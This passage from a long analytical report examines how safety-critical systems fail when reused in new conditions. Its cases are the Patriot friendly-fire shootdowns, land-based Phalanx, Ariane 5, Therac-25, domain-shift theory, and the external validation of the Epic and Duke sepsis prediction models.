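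- The people who wrote the procedures for returning aircraft had not taken account of where the Patriot batteries were.

The inquiry board estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide. It thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigators found no negligence, because the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

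### The F/A-18

Patriot has two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders told batteries to keep their launchers on standby. Patriot could then stay in automatic mode without firing, and commanders would have a second look at each target before anyone made a launcher ready.

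This precaution failed eleven days later. *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes what happened. It is by John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and studied the shootdowns for the Army. Electromagnetic interference had produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing fire for the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the batteries should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's own seeker searched for the nonexistent missile and locked on to the F/A-18.

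The standby order changed the crews' procedure and introduced a new way to fail, because an order to get ready now had the effect of an order to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. Procedural changes can cause regressions just as code changes can, and they are even easier to make without testing.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reported that a military investigation attributed the shootdown to operators at two Patriot batteries. Hawley thinks this blame is misplaced, arguing that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do and that the causes went back decades.

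### Where the automatic mode came from

One of those causes was an earlier domain transfer. An engineer at the company that built Patriot told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s US system designed to intercept the first salvo of nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Once someone gave permission to start, Safeguard's computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers that reasonable for Safeguard, because the tolerance for risk in a nuclear war would be very high. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where there is more clutter and objects are easier to misidentify.

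When the Army fielded Patriot in January 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Crews used it anyway in the Gulf War, because ballistic missiles leave too little time for people to take part in each step of an engagement. Hawley had heard of several close calls with friendly aircraft during that war, but no shootdowns. He says the Army became too confident in automatic mode after the war and later reduced the training and experience of its crews.

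Hawley's account is personal, and his evidence for the link to Safeguard is a single conversation, but it suggests how a restriction on a system's operating domain can weaken over time. The Army lifted the restriction under pressure, for a task that needed automation, and the lack of disasters then became a reason to trust the automation more widely.

### Tests that found the problem

Patriot's history gives reason to doubt the second premise's assumption that re-evaluation leads to action. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) reviewed test reports going back to the 1980s for the Army's programme on fitting equipment to the people who use it. Several operational tests had shown that Patriot's automatic logic sometimes misclassified what the radar detected. Developers did not fully correct this in later upgrades, and the information did not reach operators' training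 or procedures.

The Army assumed that crews would catch the computer's mistakes, but Hawley found that testers never checked whether crews could. When tests revealed problems with how people used the system, officials tended to treat them as isolated training issues to fix later, and most were never fixed. Similar errors recurred when the Army tested a software build intended to correct the faults of 2003.

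The Defense Science Board noted that IFF's poor performance had also been obvious in many exercises, and was puzzled that there had never been enough support to fix it properly. Philip Coyle, a former head of operational testing at the Pentagon, told Government Executive that joint tests had revealed communications problems in telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s.

Patriot's developers released new versions, and testers evaluated them and found relevant faults. But a test improves safety only if someone is required to act on a bad result by correcting the system, restricting its use or withholding the release.

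### Changed conditions and human factors

The two shootdowns had many causes, and the Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed. It helps to sort the causes by whether they would have mattered in the kind of war that suited Patriot's automatic mode, with many enemy missiles and few friendly aircraft.

Some faults would have mattered much less in the conditions the system was built for. Broad criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles are useful against an enemy who might have any of them, and they cause fewer mistakes when few friendly aircraft are nearby. Firing automatically is a reasonable response to a large salvo, since hesitation could lead to more deaths than an occasional error. These choices became dangerous in Iraq because the conditions had changed.

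The weaknesses in training would have existed anywhere. Army investigators quoted by Hawley criticised crews' preparation for emphasising "rote drills" over judgment. The prevailing advice was to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Control officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied", according to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive.

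But human factors and changed conditions were linked. As upgrades added automation, operators went from controlling engagements themselves to supervising a computer that did so. A supervisor has to recognise the unusual cases in which the computer is wrong. A crew with no practice in spotting false alarms may still do well in a war with hardly any, but the new conditions in 2003 produced far more cases of computer error than drills against missiles had prepared crews for.

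The Tornado's faulty IFF and the missing communications gear belong in neither group. The first was an equipment failure and the second a logistics problem, and either could have happened even in a war that matched the designers' expectations.

Some re-evaluations must cover the crew as well as the computer. At Dhahran, an endurance test of the computer alone could have revealed the error. For Iraq, a test of the software would have shown that it misclassified some aircraft, as earlier tests had, but not how often a crew would notice in time. Measuring that would have required real crews with ordinary training, watching a sky full of friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board's remedy likewise combined new software, displays and training to give operators more control.

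After the second shootdown, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, took the quicker step of barring them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. No Patriot launched again during the campaign, but no more Iraqi missiles arrived either. The restriction protected friendly aircraft from Patriot but made the system much less useful as a defence because, as Hawley points out, a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission.

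### A naval gun on land

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against anti-ship missiles and aircraft. In the mid-2000s the US military moved it to bases in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. The change of operating domain was at least as large as Patriot's, but the people responsible treated it as a new use from the start.

The Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM) programme combined the Phalanx gun with radars, other sensors and warning equipment. In June 2004, commanders in Iraq asked for a way to destroy mortar rounds. The programme held a first trial at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona that November and validated the ability to intercept in April 2005. The gun went to one base in Iraq in May 2005 and made its first interception in combat in March 2006, the first by any Phalanx. Bloodsworth, who ran the programme's test branch, gives these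 dates in *C-RAM* (2010).

The gun itself hardly changed. Martin (2007), in *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a presentation by a manager at its maker, Raytheon, describes the hardware of the gun mount as 99.9% common with the naval version. The important differences were mostly outside the mount:

- **Ammunition.** At sea, rounds that miss fall into the water. On land, the Navy's solid penetrator rounds could kill people when they came down, so the land version uses explosive rounds that destroy themselves if they hit nothing.
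- **Power and cooling.** A trailer carries generators and a chiller, which a ship would otherwise provide.
- **Control.** Operators can use a remote unit several kilometres from the gun, with links to other radars and to IFF.
- **Data.** Equipment on the trailer automatically records how the gun is working.

The new ammunition illustrates a risk that testing accuracy alone would miss. A naval Phalanx could have hit every mortar round and still been unsafe on a crowded base, because bullets that missed could have landed on people. Engineers found the hazard by asking what the new surroundings contained, and measuring how similar the two guns were would not have revealed it.

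The programme also introduced the system in stages, sending equipment to detect attacks and warn people in February 2005, before it sent any guns. Bloodsworth lists 15 bases with the warning equipment, and only three of them had the gun. A false warning sends people to shelter needlessly, which is much less harmful than firing at a friendly helicopter.

The Army's independent test command took part from the first trial. According to Bloodsworth, the programme fielded no modification without a safety confirmation and a report on the system's capabilities and limitations. Its staff monitored attacks around the clock, and a team analysed important ones to find shortcomings that engineers could correct in the next design. The Patriot crews at Dhahran had no recorder and had not been told how long their system could safely run.

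The evidence of success is encouraging but limited. *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, the Pentagon test office's review for the 2006 fiscal year, called the system very effective in reducing casualties and praised its rapid testing. But the review assessed detection, warning and interception together, at a time when only one base had the gun, and it gave no interception rate. It also described the crews' tactics as improvised. Bloodsworth and Martin both had reasons to present the programme favourably.

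Later, as US forces completed their withdrawal from Afghanistan, attackers fired five rockets at the airfield those forces were using. Defense Daily reported that the gun destroyed one, three landed outside the airfield, and one landed inside without harming anyone. A gun that protects an airfield has little reason to fire at rockets that will miss it, so these figures do not amount to a success rate of one in five.

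The land-based Phalanx was both a new version and a move into a new operating domain, so it does not show that moving an existing system is as safe as releasing a new version. Its makers made the changes the new domain required, and testers evaluated the result for that domain. The programme had a gun in Iraq about 11 months after the request, so this kind of adaptation and testing is possible even in wartime.

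### Commercial language models in military use

General-purpose language models can change version and domain at the same time. Companies train them for a wide range of civilian tasks, such as answering questions and writing code, and release new ones every few months. In January 2026 the Pentagon called for its forces to have access to the latest models within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

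Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was already supplying the Pentagon when it refused in February 2026 to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. It argued that the most advanced models were not yet reliable enough. Anthropic did not rule out such weapons permanently, and said it had offered to work with the department to make the technology more reliable. It also refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, for reasons that had more to do with civil liberties than reliability.

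The Pentagon replied that it had no interest in using the models in weapons without human involvement, but that suppliers must allow all lawful uses and could not dictate how it operated. Part of the dispute was about who should set the limits. The reply leaves a safety gap because a use can be lawful even if no one has tested the model for it. The department's rule on fresh approval for autonomous weapons would fill some of that gap if officials applied it to each new model.

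Some independent critics object to military uses of AI beyond fully autonomous weapons. Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2024 that commercial models already posed risks in intelligence, surveillance and target selection, where a person may still make the final decision. They warned that building on these models gives adversaries more ways to attack military systems, and that armed forces may need to keep their systems separate from commercial models altogether. On this view, testing a commercial model for its military task would not be enough, because some of the risk comes from the company's training methods and data.

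Patriot's record is relevant to the assurance that a human will be involved, because people were supervising it when it shot down both aircraft in 2003. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, and that crews must learn from experience when they can trust it. Thirty days leaves little time to gain that experience. Adapting Phalanx took about five months from the first trial to validation, even though the work was hurried, the gun's hardware had barely changed, and its only new task was to hit rockets, shells and mortar rounds.

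## Civil software reused in new conditions

In the Patriot cases, the targets, the crews' work and the software had all changed, so it is hard to tell how much harm the new conditions alone caused. Some civil failures are simpler. On its first flight, the Ariane 5 rocket used guidance software that had worked well on Ariane 4, and investigators traced its loss to the conversion of one number. Cases like this are a good test of the second premise, about what prompts re-evaluation.

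### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 made its first flight, uncrewed, on 4 June 1996. About 40 seconds after the flight sequence began, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) explains what happened.

An inertial reference unit measures a rocket's orientation and movement with gyroscopes and accelerometers. On Ariane 5, the unit sent its measurements to a main computer, which steered the rocket by swivelling the engine nozzles. The rocket carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

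That software included a routine for aligning the unit on the launch pad, which worked out which way was down and which way was north. Its results mean nothing once the rocket moves. Ariane 4's engineers had let the routine run for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, so that if something stopped the countdown in its last seconds, they could restart without repeating an alignment of 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and no need for the feature, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. The routine therefore ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off, and the failure followed in these steps:

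1. The routine calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity.
2. The software converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767.
3. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the value went over the limit. Nothing protected the conversion, so it caused an error.
4. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The standby unit shut down first.
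5. The active unit was running the same software and shut down about 0.05 seconds later, when the main computer had no working unit left to switch to.
6. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer used as if they were flight data. It swivelled the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.
7. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters came away, and the self-destruct system fired.

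Engineers had considered this kind of error when they wrote the software. They found seven variables that could cause it and protected four. Protecting all seven would have exceeded a limit on the computer's workload, and they believed the other three, including horizontal bias, were either physically limited or had a large safety margin.

They were right about Ariane 4, because its path in the first 40 seconds cannot produce a high enough value. But Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. Suppose the bias grows in proportion to velocity and reaches 7,000 on Ariane 4. That is about a fifth of the limit and looks safe, but on Ariane 5 the bias would reach 35,000 and the software would fail. The source code didn't explain why the three variables were unprotected, and the assumption was hard for outside reviewers to find in the project's large volume of documents.

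### Why no test used the new trajectory

The inertial unit went through its own rigorous tests, some under harsher conditions than those expected on Ariane 5. None used Ariane 5's trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave it out of the unit's specification.

Simulations of the whole flight offered another chance to find the fault. The planners first intended to include the real inertial units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. They considered the units already fully qualified, and their test equipment could not produce signals precise enough for the real units. The board accepted these arguments as technically valid but still saw a definite risk in assuming that a unit's own tests, or its use on Ariane 4, had validated it for Ariane 5.

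Engineers could have found the fault by putting a real unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated accelerometer signals for the planned Ariane 5 flight. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

A new rocket prompts re-evaluation much more strongly than a software release does, and Ariane 5 went through years of tests and reviews. Yet engineers skipped the tests that mattered for its inertial unit, partly because the unit was not new. The second premise therefore applies to parts of a system as well as to whole systems, since engineers may exempt an unchanged part while retesting everything around it.

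A small software change would have saved the Ariane 5 rocket. The board recommended switching off the alignment routine immediately after lift-off. It also wanted suppliers of mission-critical equipment to declare the equipment's limits. The inertial unit's supplier could have declared the highest horizontal velocity the unit could handle while the routine was running, and anyone could have compared that figure with the rocket's planned trajectory.

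### A lunar lander and a change of site

In April 2023 a lander built by the Japanese company ispace crashed on the Moon. According to the company's analysis, published the following month, the lander passed over a crater rim with a cliff about 3 km high, and the altitude measured by its sensors rose sharply. To guard against a faulty sensor, the software rejected any measurement that differed too much from its own estimate of altitude, so it rejected the correct measurements from then on. When the software's estimate reached zero, the lander was still about 5 km above the surface. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel, and then fell.

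The software assumed that a sudden large disagreement meant a broken sensor. That assumption is reasonable over fairly level ground, but ispace had changed the landing site after finishing its critical design review in February 2021. Its many landing simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the way to the new site. A simulated descent over that crater rim would have shown the fault.

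Ariane's engineers had made a similar mistake. They too had planned for random hardware failures, and in both cases the protection against a broken part cut off equipment that was working properly.

### American air traffic software in Britain

In a well-known story among software engineers, American air traffic control software failed in Britain because its developers had not allowed for longitude changing sign. The continental United States lies entirely west of the Greenwich meridian, so all its longitudes have the same sign, whereas Britain lies on both sides of the meridian.

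The evidence for this story is thin. *Reuse* (Leveson, 1999), a set of lecture slides by Nancy Leveson, a software safety specialist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), lists "British ATC" beside Ariane 5 as a case of reuse but gives no details. In an online discussion of an aircraft whose software failed between Hawaii and Japan, a programmer named Thompson wrote that he "vaguely" remembered American software that could not handle the sign change in Britain. A history of the American system by an engineer at NATS, Britain's main air traffic control provider, does not mention the fault.

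If the program dropped the sign of the longitude, as it supposedly did, an aircraft one degree east of Greenwich would appear one degree west of it, about 140 km from its true position at London's latitude. Testers could have found this fault by running a single flight plan across the meridian.

The move was a success overall. IBM had developed the system for the US Federal Aviation Administration, and Britain adopted a version of it in 1974. British controllers could see aircraft callsigns on their radar displays for the first time, and the NATS engineer credits the system with a large improvement in safety and capacity. Britain sent staff to the United States to learn the system. Over the following decades, engineers rewrote much of the software and replaced all the hardware at least three times, so the system's long record is due partly to the original move and partly to the later versions.

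### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a Canadian machine that treated cancer patients with electron beams or X-rays. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave six patients massive overdoses of radiation, and several of them died. Its maker, AECL, had reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, and removed hardware safeguards that could stop the beam independently of the software.

*Expectation of code reuse in developing new software* (Chan, 2001), a student paper at MIT, describes one fault in the borrowed code. When an operator finished typing a prescription, the software marked data entry as complete. If the operator then changed the type or energy of the beam, the software could miss the change and set up the machine with inconsistent settings. Chan links this fault to an overdose in Tyler, Texas.

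Leveson and Weiss (2004) point out in *Making Embedded Software Reuse Practical and Safe* that the same error was harmless on the Therac-20. That machine's safety record came from its software and hardware together, but AECL carried over only the software, assuming it was safe without the hardware safeguards. A tester could have checked this assumption on the Therac-25 by editing a prescription just after completing it and measuring the beam.

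The new code also had a dangerous fault. Before each treatment, the software ran a set-up routine many times and used a variable in which zero meant the settings were consistent. On every 256th pass the variable overflowed to zero, so the software skipped a check on a part of the machine that shapes the beam. Chan attributes overdoses in Yakima, Washington, and Hamilton, Ontario, to this fault. Rewriting all the software would therefore not have made the machine safe, and Chan blames poor testing and documentation more than reuse.

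AECL left software out of its analysis of possible faults, partly because programs do not wear out. But the reused software already contained a fault, which became deadly because AECL had removed the hardware that made it harmless.

### The Goddard study

Accidents show how reuse can fail, but not how often it works. *An Analysis of Errors in a Reuse-Oriented Development Environment* (Thomas, Delis and Basili, 1997) reports error counts for seven simulators, with 3,259 components between them, written at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center. As developers created each component, they recorded whether it was new or reused and how much of it they had changed.

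| Origin of component | Number | Errors per 1,000 statements, all tests | Errors per 1,000 statements, system and acceptance tests | Errors that took over a day to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | 1,095 | 13.0 | 8.4 | 10% |
| Reused, more than 25% changed | 152 | 14.0 | 8.9 | 18% |
| Reused, less than 25% changed | 517 | 7.4 | 2.5 | 13% |
| Reused unchanged | 1,495 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 22% |

Unchanged components had less than a tenth as many errors per statement as new ones. Slightly changed components had about six times the error rate of unchanged ones, and heavily changed components were no better than new ones. These figures support keeping a mature system. They also partly support the third premise, because small changes introduced far fewer errors than large ones.

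Some of the difference may come from how developers chose components. The components they reused unchanged were about half as long as new ones and had fewer links to other components. Length alone does not explain the difference, because shorter components in these projects generally had more errors per statement. But developers may have reused code for easier tasks, and many of the faults in that code had already been removed in earlier projects.

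The study measured reuse within a familiar domain, which Thomas and colleagues describe as narrow. All seven programs were simulators from a single organisation. Thomas and colleagues also cite earlier work at Goddard, which found that when the domain changed substantially, the share of code that developers could reuse unchanged fell to between 40% and 50% for programs in Ada, the language of the seven simulators, and to less than 10% for programs in FORTRAN. These percentages measure how much code developers could reuse unchanged, but not how safe that code was.

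Leveson and Weiss view Goddard's record less favorably, saying that reuse was about 70% in the next project but then declined until the savings no longer covered the cost of making components reusable. In the seven simulators, by contrast, the unchanged share rose from 4% in the first to 89% in the last. Both accounts could be right if later projects differed more from the ones the components were written for.

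In the study, unit tests, which check components separately, missed every error in unchanged components that took more than a day to correct. These errors appeared only in system or acceptance tests. There were only about 13 of them, but the finding fits the Ariane case, in which engineers relied on separate tests of the inertial unit and left it out of the full simulations.

### Correct software in the wrong system

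Leveson argues in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* that software's safe use in an earlier environment "provides no information about its safety in the current one". She thinks people who disagree confuse reliability with safety. Reliable software does what its designers specified, but most accidents involving software happen when it does that and the designers have misunderstood what would be safe. She also thinks reused software is probably less safe than new software, because its designers made their decisions for a different system and environment.

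The Goddard figures do not refute Leveson. Only about two of the 58 errors in unchanged components came from requirements or functional specifications, where she expects the dangerous mistakes to be, but such mistakes should be rare when each new simulator does much the same job as the last. Ariane's inertial software would also have looked excellent by Goddard's measure while it flew on Ariane 4.

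As with the pedestrian detector, old evidence keeps some value where the same situations recur, so "no information" is still too strong. Ariane 4's flights were good evidence about any part of the software whose inputs did not change on Ariane 5, but not about how the software would handle horizontal velocities that Ariane 4 never reached. Engineers could have identified which parts were affected only by analysing the new flight.

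Leveson studied five losses, and reuse in a new environment explains only some of them:

- **Ariane 5** is the clearest case of nearly unchanged software in new conditions.
- **Mars Climate Orbiter** used software from an earlier spacecraft with one important change. According to its developers, the old thruster equation contained an unlabelled factor of 4.45 to convert imperial units to metric. They replaced the equation because the new spacecraft had different thrusters, and the factor disappeared with it. Acceptance tests missed the error because the hand-calculated figures used for comparison contained the same mistake.
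- **SOHO**, a solar observatory, had completed a successful two-year mission when its operators lost contact with it for four months. They had modified its command procedures and left out a necessary command. The changes had received very little testing or review.
- **A Titan rocket** put a military satellite in a useless orbit after an engineer entered a wrong constant.
- **Mars Polar Lander** probably crashed because its software requirements did not mention false signals from the landing legs.

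The SOHO and Mars Climate Orbiter failures show the risks of changing software as much as the risks of reusing it. In both cases, the second premise held only weakly, because the change led to some checking but not enough. Leveson chose her cases because they were failures, so they cannot show how often reuse is safe.

Her practical advice is more moderate than her claim about past use. She accepts reuse if engineers analyse the software's safety in its new system, and she does not think testing alone is enough. This work can be expensive. Leveson and Weiss describe how United Space Alliance, a NASA contractor, adapted GPS receivers from aircraft for use in spacecraft. The company expected to need little testing, but the work took far more time and money than planned. Some design faults had never shown up in aircraft, which fly for minutes or hours, but could appear on much longer space flights.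 Long running time exposed the fault in Patriot's clock in a similar way. Vendors had also left some known errors uncorrected because they had no effect on existing users.

Leveson and Weiss propose reusing a system's specification instead of its code. The specification would record why designers made each decision and what they assumed about the environment, so that engineers could check those assumptions before producing new code. Leveson and Weiss report that developers have maintained TCAS, a system that helps aircraft avoid collisions, through several versions by changing and validating such a specification first. They give no error rates for those versions, and Leveson helped create the original specification.

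Leveson suggests that rewriting old software may be the right choice if a proper analysis of it would cost too much or is beyond current methods. The new software would be designed for the conditions of the new domain, but it would lack the low error rate of mature code.

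## Why learned models lose accuracy when conditions change

Engineers could have worked out which parts of Ariane's inertial software the new trajectory would affect by reading the code and listing its inputs. Nobody can do this with a learned model's numerical weights, so the first premise, about how far past evidence carries over, needs a separate test for learned models. Much of the best evidence comes from medicine, where many hospitals have tried the same model and published the results.

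### What can change in the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which developers trained and tested a model and the data it meets in use. Let x be an input, such as a photograph of an eye, and y the right answer, such as whether the eye is diseased. The joint distribution P(x, y) gives how often each input and answer occur together, and there are two ways to split it:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

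**Covariate shift** is a change in the inputs, P(x), while the right answer for each input stays the same. Screening for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness, is an example. Established programmes photograph the retina with a tabletop camera after widening the pupil with eye drops. In poorer countries, field workers often use handheld cameras without drops, which reduces the share of gradable images by about 20%, according to *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System*. The signs of disease are the same, but the model has to find them in darker, blurrier pictures than the ones it learned from. The detector's move to the market district was also a covariate shift.

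**Label shift** is a change in how common each answer is, P(y), while cases with the same answer look the same as before. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, ranged from 2.2% to 7.1% across four US health systems. Suppose a model raises an alarm for 60% of patients with sepsis and 5% of those without. Then 21% of its alarms are correct where 2.2% of patients have sepsis, and 48% are correct where 7.1% do, so nurses have more reason to trust the alarms where sepsis is more common.

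**Concept shift** is a change in P(y | x), the relation between input and answer. Sepsis, for example, has several definitions, and the same patient record can meet one but not another. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* describes a model whose developer identified sepsis cases from hospital bills and dated each one from when a clinician intervened. Researchers at Michigan used criteria closer to those of US health authorities. A model that learned the developer's definition perfectly would still make mistakes under the researchers' definition.

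These shifts often occur together, and a model can make their effects worse by learning clues that work only where it was trained. In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia in chest X-rays from several US hospital systems. A network could identify an X-ray's hospital system almost perfectly. Pneumonia was far more common in one system than in the others, so identifying the system helped a network predict the diagnosis, but that clue is useless at hospitals outside the training data.

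### A mathematical limit on the loss

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper bound on the error of a yes-or-no classifier h that moves from a source domain S to a target domain T:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- **ε_S(h) and ε_T(h)** are the classifier's error rates in the old and new domains.
- **d(S, T)** measures how different the two domains look to models of this type. Take any two such models and measure how often they disagree with each other in each domain. The divergence d is twice the largest gap between those two rates that any pair of models can produce.
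- **λ** adds the old-domain and new-domain error rates of a single model, the one of this type for which that sum is lowest.

The proof compares h with that best joint model, h\*. In the new domain, h's error rate is at most h\*'s error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most ½d higher than in the old domain. In the old domain, they can disagree only when at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

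Suppose the pedestrian detector is wrong on 2% of daytime images. Two models of its type disagree on 1% of daytime images and 31% of night images, a gap of 30 percentage points, and no other pair has a larger gap. The model of this type with the lowest combined error is wrong on 1% of daytime images and 2% of night images, for a total of 3%. The upper bound on the detector's error at night is the sum of its daytime error, the gap and the combined error, or 2 + 30 + 3 = 35%. Its real error at night might be 3% or 34%, since both are consistent with the bound.

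The company would struggle to calculate even that figure. To know λ it needs labelled night images, and if it had enough of those it could test the detector on them. Without them it has to assume that some model does well in both domains. Ben-David and colleagues warn that if no model does, training on the old domain alone offers no hope of a good classifier for the new one. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) adds that processing the data to reduce the divergence between two domains may not be enough when no single model suits both.

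The divergence d is difficult as well, because it involves a search over every pair of models, and *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) notes that it may be hard to estimate in practice. Estimating it from m unlabelled images from each domain also adds a term for sampling error:

4 √[(2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m]

Here 1 − δ is the confidence level, and v is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible a type of model is. With 10,000 images from each domain, 95% confidence and a very simple model with v = 10, this term alone is 0.57, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing. With v = 1 million, which is modest for a neural network, the company would need about 80 billion images from each domain to reduce the term to 0.1.

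So the theorem shows what a successful move depends on but gives no usable guarantee for a modern vision system. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training on a mixture of old and new labelled data, with weight α on the new data. Their result is a reason to retrain locally, because the part of the error that comes from the difference between domains shrinks in proportion to 1 − α as that weight increases.

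### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic health record software to a large share of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUROC of 1. Epic reported values of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model.

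*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's health system and found an area under the ROC curve of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), despite alerting on 18% of all hospitalisations. Clinicians responding only to each patient's first alert would have had to examine eight patients to find one case.

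Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis used a different definition of sepsis and was not wrong. His team also excluded scores from after a clinician had acted, because an alert at that point is of little use. The model therefore scored below Epic's figures partly because the test was stricter, and it would probably have scored lower on that test at Epic's own sites too.

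Results elsewhere suggest that the definition does not explain all of the lost accuracy. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. It attributed 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. A hospital could not have predicted the model's accuracy on its own patients from another hospital's results.

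In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had tuned it first. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUROC, version 2 | Alert threshold (0–100) | Alerted patients who had sepsis |
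|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 5.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 7.1% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.7% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 2.2% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Version 1 ran silently on the same patients and scored between 0.65 and 0.84. Version 2 was better at every site and on every measure. This evidence is unusually direct because it compares the two versions in the same hospitals over the same months.

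It is less clear why version 2 did better. Epic had switched to a different type of model, added local tuning and addressed earlier criticisms, including the model's use of antibiotics as a clue to sepsis. Every site had tuned the model, so the study couldn't measure what tuning contributed. The comparison may also slightly favour version 2, because its alerts could have prompted clinicians to order the tests and antibiotics that count towards a diagnosis of sepsis. However, the researchers found no change in how often sepsis was recorded.

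Even with local tuning, the hospitals needed different thresholds. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases and would have caught fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The study excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria in their first hour, before the blood count that the model needs was available. The researchers advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients.

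By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, according to Epic, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. On this evidence, many of those still using the original would have been better off with the new version, even though they weren't moving the system into a new domain.

### A sepsis model that travelled well

Duke University's Sepsis Watch is the best example of a learned model that stayed accurate when conditions changed. Duke trained this neural network on its own hospital's records from 2014 and 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021, in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (2025). The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960, about as good as the 0.88 and 0.94 from earlier tests at Duke, despite the new state,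 the years that had passed and the pandemic.

Valan and colleagues partly credit diverse training data. About 30% of the patients in Duke's training data were Black, and the share at the Ohio sites ranged from 3% to 30%, so the new populations were within the range of the training data. The definition of sepsis and the clinical setting also stayed the same. The definition came from earlier work and used vital signs, laboratory results and an order for a blood culture. It depended little on how a hospital bills or labels its patients, which left less room for concept shift. The study also covered only the first 36 hours after arrival in an emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that Epic's version 2 also did better where more sepsis began in the emergency department, perhaps because infections that patients arrive with are easier to predict than those that develop during a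 long stay.

The Ohio test was retrospective and Duke's own researchers took part in it, so nobody has yet shown that alerts there would help patients. If each of the four departments sets its threshold so that one alert in five is correct, the model catches 76% of sepsis cases at the largest but only 27% at a small standalone one, even though the small one had the highest AUROC. A high AUROC means the model ranks patients well, but where sepsis is rare, even a good ranking can put many patients without sepsis above the threshold.

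Sepsis Watch seems to be an exception. *Transferability and interpretability of the sepsis prediction models* says that most newly proposed risk models do worse on outside patients, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, calls results like Sepsis Watch's uncommon.

### Retinal screening in Thailand and India

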